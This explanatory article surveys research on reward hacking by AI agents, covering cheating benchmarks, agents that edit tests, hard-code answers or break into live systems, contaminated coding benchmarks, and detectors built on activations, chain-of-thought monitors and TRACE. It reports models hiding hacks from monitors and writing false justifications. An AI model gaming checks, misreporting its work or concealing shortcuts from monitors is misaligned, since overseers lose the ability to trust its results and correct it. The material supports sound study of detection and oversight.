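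Correctness is hard to measure when the official grader is faulty and an agent may have edited it. Gomez had two AI models independently write rules for judging the solutions, using only the problem statements. The two sets of rules did not genuinely conflict in any of 424 disputed runs. Of the 85 runs with hacking, the agent edited test files in 35 and hard-coded answers in 50.

The study mainly aimed to see what agents do when they have an alternative to hacking. Some agents were given a way to report a suspected defect to an independent authority, some were given a written policy against hacking, and some were given both.

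| What the agents had | Runs with hacking |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| One sentence against hacking in the instructions | 16.9% |
| A way to report defects | 15.0% |
| A written policy | 9.7% |
| A written policy and a way to report defects | 5.3% |

With both measures in place, six of the eight models never hacked, and the share of problems solved did not fall detectably. The hacking rate on impossible tasks therefore depends partly on the choices available. More agents will cheat when they can only fail or cheat than when they can also say that the task is broken.

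The experiment has also happened by accident. Gomez recounts an internal cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI in which agents were given tasks that were impossible as configured. The agents looked for workarounds instead of reporting the defects, and broke into the live systems of a major AI platform. The 198 tasks that no model had previously solved made up 22 percent of the evaluation but 93 percent of what the agents discussed with each other on a channel they had improvised.

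### Current rates, and why they disagree

By late 2026, several organizations were publishing cheating rates for individual models. Gray Swan runs a public tracker, and CheatBench appeared in September. Three models appear in both sets of published results.

| Model | Gray Swan | CheatBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 75% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 77.9% |

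Both put Claude Opus 5.5 far below the other two, but they differ on which of those two is worse. The Gray Swan figures come from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which describes reward hacking on the tracker as exploiting loopholes to score well without actually completing a task. Gray Swan uses 25 scenarios and says it funds its public evaluations independently.

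The most striking difference is between two OpenAI models. GPT-6.2 Astra hacked in 0.8 percent of Gray Swan's tests, whereas the earlier GPT-6 Astra's rate on CheatBench was 47 percent. These figures aren't directly comparable because the tests differ, and some of the difference may reflect improvement between the two versions.

Much of the rest probably comes from what each benchmark counts. CheatBench gives agents an assignment that implies honest work and leaves a clue to the answer within reach. In one task, the agent competes in a game to identify a photograph's location, and the image's metadata points to a file with the coordinates. Noticing the clue doesn't count as cheating, but trying to read the file does, even if the attempt fails. A district would get a similar figure by leaving an answer key on a desk and counting the pupils who looked at it, whether or not they copied anything.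 Both figures measure willingness to use a route and are weak evidence of how many points the route supplied.

An average across tasks can hide large differences between them. CheatBench weights ten categories equally, and Claude Opus 5.5's cheating rate was zero in five of them but 62 percent in mathematical research. In one task there, the model must prove an open conjecture independently, and opening a planted archive with a claimed proof counts as cheating. The model's average over the other nine categories is about 5.6 percent, close to Gray Swan's figure.

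Phan and colleagues count opening the archive as cheating because the assignment asks for independent work or describes an assessment. Mathematicians normally look up earlier work, and Phan and colleagues agree that doing so would be fine for an ordinary request. They chose not to list every forbidden act, since people rarely do this in practice and the agent could tell from a list what the test is about. As a result, some recorded cheating may be a misunderstanding about what the user allowed.

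The effects of small wording changes support this concern. In a chess task, cheating fell sharply when Phan and colleagues replaced a sentence asking agents to beat the best chess algorithms with one asking them to show their ability against other players. *CheatBench* also tested explicit reminders, such as an instruction not to cheat. These could reduce cheating substantially but didn't reliably prevent it, so misunderstanding can't explain all of it. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, which tried four scenarios on OpenAI and Anthropic models, likewise found that results were highly sensitive to the prompt.

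How often a model cheats can also depend on its harness, the program that gives the model its tools and passes its commands to a computer. A published rate therefore describes a model in a particular harness. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated 41.6 percent of the time in its own developer's harness and 96.6 percent in a general-purpose one. For GPT-6 Astra, the two figures were 51.7 and 49.2 percent.

Finding a route and using it are also separate steps:

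cheating rate = share of runs that find the clue × share of those that use it

A model that finds half the clues and uses 40 percent of them has the same 20 percent cheating rate as a model that finds every clue and uses 20 percent of them, although the second is better at finding clues and less likely to use the ones it finds. On matched tasks, Phan and colleagues found that the older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came across fewer clues than three newer models and also used a smaller share of those they came across. Even so, GPT-5 cheated on 95 percent of the photograph tasks and 5 percent of the protein-design tasks.

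On tasks that are hard but possible, the cheating rate also depends on ability, because a model that solves more tasks honestly has fewer left to cheat on. Suppose one model solves 80 percent of its tasks honestly and cheats on all the rest, for a cheating rate of 20 percent. Another solves only 20 percent honestly and cheats on half the rest, for a rate of 40 percent. The first model has the lower rate even though it cheats more often when it gets stuck. Impossible tasks avoid this problem because no model can solve them honestly, which is a good reason to keep using them despite their ambiguity.

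Other published rates differ for simpler reasons. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave agents multi-step tasks with shortcuts such as skipping a verification step, and rates across 13 models ran from 0 to 13.9 percent. An audit of Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems, found cheating in 16 of 464 successful runs, or 3.4 percent. That figure leaves out agents that tried to cheat and failed. *Every Model Cheats* (2026), which describes the audit, counts those attempts too, along with agents that probe the testing system.

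The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a language model review everything an agent did and mark any step that breaks the rules or goes outside the task's permitted scope. Because the reviewer may miss some cases, AISI treats the cheating rates it measures as lower bounds. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI also warns that the harm could grow even if the rate stays the same, since more capable models may find methods that are harder to detect.

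Low rates can also add up. According to TechRadar, Gray Swan points out that agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day in ordinary work. If an agent had an independent 0.8 percent chance of cheating at each opportunity, it would have about a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities. Ordinary opportunities may be less tempting than the tracker's scenarios, but the calculation shows why Gray Swan wants rates very close to zero.

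### High scores without solving a task

The rates so far describe what models do, whereas a team at the University of California, Berkeley, examined how many routes were available. The team built an agent solely to exploit the graders of eight well-known benchmarks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the agent scored 100 percent on six of them, about 98 percent on GAIA and 73 percent on OSWorld, without solving any tasks.

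This experiment is like the impossible-task experiment, except that it removes the optimizer's ability instead of the solution. The agent did no honest work, so f(V) contributed nothing and every point came through h(B). The result proves that all eight benchmarks had open routes and that anyone willing to use them could have gotten a high score, but not that developers' published scores were false. In the Cybench audit, most successful runs showed no sign of cheating.

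The Berkeley group later used its experience to write a checklist for benchmark designers. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes eight flaws that recur in past incidents and a system that uses coding agents to search benchmarks for them. The automated search takes less human effort and may find variations that people would miss, but because it is based on past flaws, it will probably be worse at finding new kinds.

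Designers can apply a simpler version of the same test before release. In *Incident-Arena*, a benchmark in which agents repair broken online services, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) run every task once with a correct repair and once with no action. The repair has to pass and doing nothing has to fail, which exposes graders that give credit for doing nothing. They also have agents deliberately try to cheat on each task, to look for graders that can be fooled with some effort.

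Weak graders also pass honest mistakes. Fu and colleagues cite a finding that 7.8 percent of all fixes on SWE-bench, a popular programming benchmark, counted as correct but failed the developers' own tests. Some of those fixes may be hacks, but many could be honest attempts with a bug that the benchmark's tests didn't cover. As in the study of multi-agent coding, someone has to read the code to find out why two graders disagree.

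### SWE-bench Verified and teaching to the test

SWE-bench gives a model a real problem report from an open-source software project and runs the project's tests on the model's fix. According to Zeng and colleagues, annotators working on an improved version in 2024 flagged 38.3 percent of sampled tasks for unclear descriptions and 61.1 percent for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI published the tasks that passed this review as SWE-bench Verified, and developers widely used its scores to compare coding models.

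In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited still rejected correct solutions. *Every Model Cheats* describes how the Berkeley team's agent had meanwhile scored 100 percent on the same benchmark by making every test report a pass. Closing that route would not have fixed the faulty tests or removed the problems from the models' training data.

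A model that has seen the problems in training can score higher without a matching improvement in its ability to fix unfamiliar software. The bypass variable can change without any decision to cheat, because the problems and their solutions are public and developers train models on large collections of public code. Developers who choose training data because it raises the benchmark score are more like the school that deliberately drills its pupils for the test.

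The faulty tests increase the effect of memory. If a test requires a detail missing from the problem description, a competent programmer will usually fail it, while a model that has memorized the original fix may pass. Suppose 10 percent of a benchmark's tasks have such tests. An honest programmer who solves all the other tasks and passes a tenth of these by luck would average 91 percent. A model that scores 96 percent has probably gained some of its points from memory, and the tasks with faulty tests are the obvious place to check. They work much like the questions with wrong answers in the key, except that the faults are accidental.

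Researchers still use SWE-bench Verified to test smaller systems. *FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small coding model from Microsoft solved 61.5 percent of SWE-bench Verified and 37.6 percent of the newer SWE-bench Pro. SWE-bench Pro has longer tasks and may be harder, so the gap between the scores doesn't measure memorization. To estimate how much memorization contributed, researchers would need new versions of the same problems, with different details but the same difficulty.

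## Detection from the optimizer's reasoning and internal states

An AI system that did its task honestly and one that took a new route to its proxy can produce identical results. In the same way, a teacher can't tell from a correct answer whether a pupil solved the problem or copied from an answer key, but might be able to tell from the pupil's working. Developers can examine two records of how a model reached its result. The chain of thought is the text that many models write before they answer, and the activations are the numbers that a model's internal layers compute along the way.

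### When every measurement looks good

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) considers an AI system whose overseers check its work with several measurements. If they all look good, either the outcome is good or something has interfered with the measurements. The overseers know which is true only in easier cases.

Suppose the district judges schools by a reading test, teachers' ratings and recordings of pupils reading aloud. It has inspected a few small schools closely and knows their results are sound. Roger and colleagues call this group the trusted set. They call the other schools, for which the district has only the three measures, the untrusted set. An untrusted case with good measurements is a real positive if the outcome is good and a fake positive if it isn't.

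They graded each detector by the probability that it scores a random real positive above a random fake one. This statistic is called the AUROC. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1. They built four datasets:

| Dataset | Question | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Is the diamond still there after a short program runs? | Shine, hardness and printed contents of the vault | Four techniques clearly beat the simple baselines |
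| Generated stories | Will the AI in the story reach its profit target? | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a phone call and the transactions | Three techniques beat the baselines |
| Text properties | Does a text meet a certain condition? | Three features of a rewritten version | Two techniques beat the baselines |
| Function correctness | Is a program correct? | 5 to 10 test cases | Nothing beat the simplest baselines |

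All the techniques start with a language model that predicts the measurements. To predict that a vault will look full, the model may have to compute whether a diamond is actually inside, so its activations may contain that information. One simple baseline is to train the model on only the trusted cases and hope that what it learns carries over to the harder ones.

The most promising technique, probing for evidence of tampering, uses cases where the measurements disagree. If a school alters its test scores but forgets to alter the recordings, the conflict shows that something is wrong. Roger and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to distinguish such conflicting cases from trusted ones. They then applied it to cases where every measurement looked good, expecting successful tampering to resemble failed tampering inside the model. Another technique trains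 a probe to separate trusted positives from untrusted ones, in the hope that fake positives will look the least like the trusted cases.

The failure on function correctness matters most because that dataset is closest to what developers face in practice. One cause was that the model predicted individual test results poorly, with an AUROC of 0.77 compared with 0.97 for the diamond measurements. Another may be that conflicting measurements are weak evidence of tampering in this dataset, since a program that passes some tests and fails others usually has a bug.

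On the generated stories, some probes trained on the trusted set scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rank fake positives above real ones. They had learned a feature that correlated with good outcomes in the easy cases and with tampering in the hard ones. An overseer would have needed true labels for the hard cases to notice this.

These experiments used small models and fixed datasets. They did not test an AI system that was trying to avoid detection, which Roger and colleagues left to later work.

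### Unusual activity inside a model

Later researchers have mostly pursued a more general version of the idea, mechanistic anomaly detection, which requires no theory of how a system might cheat. A detector learns what a model's internal activity looks like on trusted examples and flags outputs that come from unusual activity. In the bypass equation, the trusted examples come from cases where B is still at B₀.

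Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when a question mentioned one set of names, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it mentioned another, such as Bob. Their detectors learned from easy Alice questions and then had to distinguish the two modes on hard questions. One common score measures how far an activation vector x lies from the trusted average μ, allowing for the normal spread Σ:

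distance² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Some detectors did very well on some tasks, especially arithmetic, but none worked across all models and tasks. For Llama 3.1 8B, average AUROCs on non-arithmetic tasks were all below 0.8, and many were close to chance. Combining detectors might not help much, because tasks that were hard for one type of detector were usually hard for the others.

Detectors did better on most tasks with an earlier version of the data that used only the names Alice and Bob. Johnston and colleagues suspect that those detectors were partly recognizing the name instead of the faulty reasoning. A developer who saw only the higher scores would have trusted the detectors too much.

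Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid using activations because earlier work had shown that a model can misbehave while its activations look normal. They instead test whether trusted examples can explain an output. They make many small random changes to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and record how each one affects its performance on the trusted examples and on the output in question. If performance on both rises and falls together, the two probably depend on the same mechanism. If not, the output may come from a mechanism the trusted examples don't use.

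The main tests used backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that appear only when an input contains a certain trigger. For language models, the AUROC was at least 0.98 across several types of backdoor, including in models where detectors based on activations failed. This is much better than the earlier results, but the researchers had planted the backdoors themselves. A shortcut that a model learns in ordinary training may share more internal mechanisms with its intended behavior, which would make the shortcut harder to isolate.

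Anomaly detection can also flag honest work, because a model that finds a new and correct way to solve a problem may look as unusual as one that cheats. Better statistics can't fully solve this problem, and it gets worse as developers give models tasks less like anything in the trusted set.

Developers who already have examples of cheating can train a detector on them. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes a classifier that learns from the activations of two versions of a model, one trained on examples of reward hacking and one control. It estimates whether a response is a hack while the model is still writing it, so a developer could in principle stop the response early. Like a search for known tampering code, this approach is best suited to routes that resemble the examples.

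### Reading the reasoning

Written reasoning is easier to use because people and other models can read it. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) reports that a frontier model often wrote out its plans to subvert a task, and that GPT-4o, suitably prompted, was very effective at spotting them. In one trick from OpenAI's research, the model ended the tests early so that they seemed to pass. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) reports that a monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60 percent of these cases, and one that also read the reasoning caught 95 percent.

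A more recent test had the opposite result. The UK's AI Security Institute used GPT-6.2 Astra to monitor GPT-6 Astra in a security simulation. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), the monitor missed 19 percent of violations when it saw only the actions, but 51 percent when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation doesn't include an explanation for the difference or the number of cases. The institute warns that models from the same family may have similar blind spots. The monitor may also have accepted plausible excuses in the reasoning. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) describes research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

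A model's written reasoning can also omit what led to its answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes a study in which researchers added hints to test questions and examined cases where a hint changed the answer. Exame reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. When the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often wrote false justifications.

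Those percentages may understate how informative the reasoning is. Exame describes a later paper by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who found that a hint can influence the written steps even when the steps don't mention it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful on other measures.

How much a model's reasoning reveals also depends on how hard the task is. A model that needs many steps usually has to write them down, but it can use a simple hint without mentioning it. Monitoring the reasoning therefore works better against elaborate schemes and is weakest against easy shortcuts, such as copying a visible answer.

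Monitoring also depends on models having little control over what their reasoning reveals. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a study that instructed models to constrain their reasoning, for example by avoiding the word "chromosome" while answering a genetics question. Success rates ranged from 0.1 to 36.1 percent, with most models below 10 percent. But Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro had unusually strong control, which nobody knew at its release because the test didn't exist yet. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi concludes from Google's tests that the newer Argon model's reasoning is readable by default. Argon can often defeat monitoring when it has a reason to, but doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks.

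### What happened when Google penalized the reasoning

If a monitor can spot shortcuts in a model's reasoning, developers could penalize the model whenever the monitor raises an alarm. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google did something similar by accident, when a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning.

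Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng, states that talk of shortcuts in the model's reasoning, measured by the frequency of hacking-related terms, fell by 61 percent. Over the same run, features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

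A developer who watched only the reasoning would have thought the problem was more than half solved. If the features of the solutions track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks by the end for every 100 at the start, and the number of silent hacks among them rose from about 11 to about 46.

In a similar Google run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, although both results come from a small run that was not part of any production model. Even with the penalty, most hacks were still visible in the reasoning at the end. Longer training might have hidden more of them, but we can't tell from the figures.

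In the bypass equation for this failure, the goal V is honest work, the proxy P is a lack of alarms from the monitor, and the bypass variable B is how openly the model discusses its shortcuts. While nobody penalized the reasoning, B was roughly constant, so fewer alarms meant fewer shortcuts. With the penalty, training could reduce alarms by making the model either take fewer shortcuts or talk about them less. A detector that developers use as a training target therefore becomes a proxy itself, and it can fail in the same way as the score it was supposed to protect.

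After a model is trained against a detector, a drop in correct alarms can mean that the model takes fewer shortcuts or that the detector misses more of them. This applies to any detector, including one that reads activations. Suppose a model takes 100 shortcuts in 1,000 runs and the detector catches 80 of them. After training, the detector catches only 10. The model may now take 12 shortcuts, in which case the detector still works well, or it may take 60, in which case the detector misses 50. The developer needs another check to tell which has happened.

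Even without training on a monitor, less direct pressure can make a model's reasoning uninformative. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments that added a standard penalty for drifting too far from the original model's behavior. With this penalty, which was unrelated to monitoring, the model still learned to hack, but it wrote in its reasoning that it was solving the problem properly.

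It is an open question how much developers can use a detector before it becomes unreliable. Roger and colleagues wanted to use detection to train AI systems not to tamper, perhaps by discarding the most suspicious runs. If detection doesn't affect training, a developer may learn about tampering but continue to reward it. thezvi quotes Google's current compromise, which is to use alarms to find and repair flawed training environments but not to train directly against its monitors. Repairing an environment closes the route, so concealing it no longer earns the model any reward. Developers who kept making changes until the alarms stopped would still select to some degree for tampering that doesn't trigger them, but presumably much more weakly than a penalty applied throughout training would.

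### How early the answer is ready

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) describes TRACE, a method for detecting when a model uses a shortcut to earn reward. TRACE cuts off the model's reasoning at various points, makes it answer immediately, and records the average reward. A model that solves the task as intended usually needs most of its reasoning to get the answer right. A model using a shortcut can often earn the reward almost at once, even if its full reasoning looks careful.

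The TRACE score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of reasoning used. In this invented example, connecting the points with straight lines gives the scores in the last column:

| Reasoning used | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | TRACE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Shortcut | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |

The method uses the same reward as training, so it doesn't require the correct answers. Wang and colleagues set the threshold for suspicion at the model's average score before training, when they assume it was honest.

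The researchers trained models on math and programming problems with planted flaws. In one math version, the correct answer appeared in the prompt, disguised as a problem number. In another, the grader accepted any negative number. To find out which responses depended on a shortcut, the researchers removed it, for example by replacing the answer in the prompt with a wrong one, and checked whether the model then failed.

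They measured detection with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector finds most of the shortcuts and raises few false alarms. For one small model trained with hints, TRACE scored nearly 1.0 in math, while a monitor, a much larger model that read the reasoning, scored about 0.7. In programming, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1. TRACE also stayed above 0.8 in math when only part of the training data contained a flaw.

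TRACE can help find a flaw that nobody suspected. Wang and colleagues sorted responses into two groups by their TRACE scores and asked a language model how the groups differed. The model identified the disguised problem numbers. Grouping responses by the monitor's judgments didn't reveal them.

TRACE depends on shortcuts taking less reasoning than the task. Easy problems break this assumption because an honest model may know the answer at once and still write a long explanation. Multiple-choice questions are also a problem because a model can guess from the options. TRACE was useless for one small model that learned to skip its reasoning. If the original model already used shortcuts, the threshold would be too high and some hacks would go undetected. The planted flaws were also simpler than most real ones.

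TRACE and ordinary monitoring have partly opposite weaknesses. When Wang and colleagues made a hint harder to use by turning it into a small calculation, the model had to write out the calculation, and a large monitor could catch it. TRACE should do best with the direct hints that the monitor missed. But Wang and colleagues expect that penalizing high TRACE scores in training would make the scores unreliable, for the same reason that penalizing reasoning makes the reasoning unreliable, though they didn't test this.

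### Comparison with outside checks

These methods examine how a model reached its result, whereas an audit measure or a strict grader checks the result itself.

| Method | What it examines | What it assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit measure or strict grader | The result | The new route doesn't affect the second check | A route fools both checks, or the second check rejects good work |
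| Anomaly detection | Activations, or the effect of changing weights | Trusted examples cover normal work | Honest but unfamiliar work looks strange, or a shortcut looks normal |
| Reading the reasoning | The model's text | The text reflects what led to the answer | The text omits the shortcut or misleads the monitor |
| TRACE | How soon the model can earn the reward | The shortcut takes less reasoning than the task | Easy problems raise false alarms, or a shortcut takes as long as the task |

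For most purposes, an outside check gives better evidence of whether the work is good. A strict grader's result doesn't depend on the model's written reasoning or its activations. Researchers also use outside checks to find out whether the other methods work. Wang and colleagues had to close each route to label their examples, and Roger and colleagues needed true labels to discover that some probes ranked cases backwards.

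Internal evidence is most useful when it is impractical to run an outside check on everything. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs contain a shortcut, and a detector catches 9 of them but also flags 5 percent of the other 990. It will flag about 59 runs, about 15 percent of which contain a shortcut. A flag alone doesn't justify punishing a model or discarding its work, but a developer who carefully checks all 59 flagged runs will find 9 of the 10 shortcuts. Checking 59 runs at random would be unlikely to find more than one or two.

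Internal evidence can also reveal what an additional grader misses, such as the stored answers that passed both graders in the multi-agent coding study. If a model's reasoning mentions copying the expected answers, a reader can spot the route even if they hadn't thought to change the test inputs.
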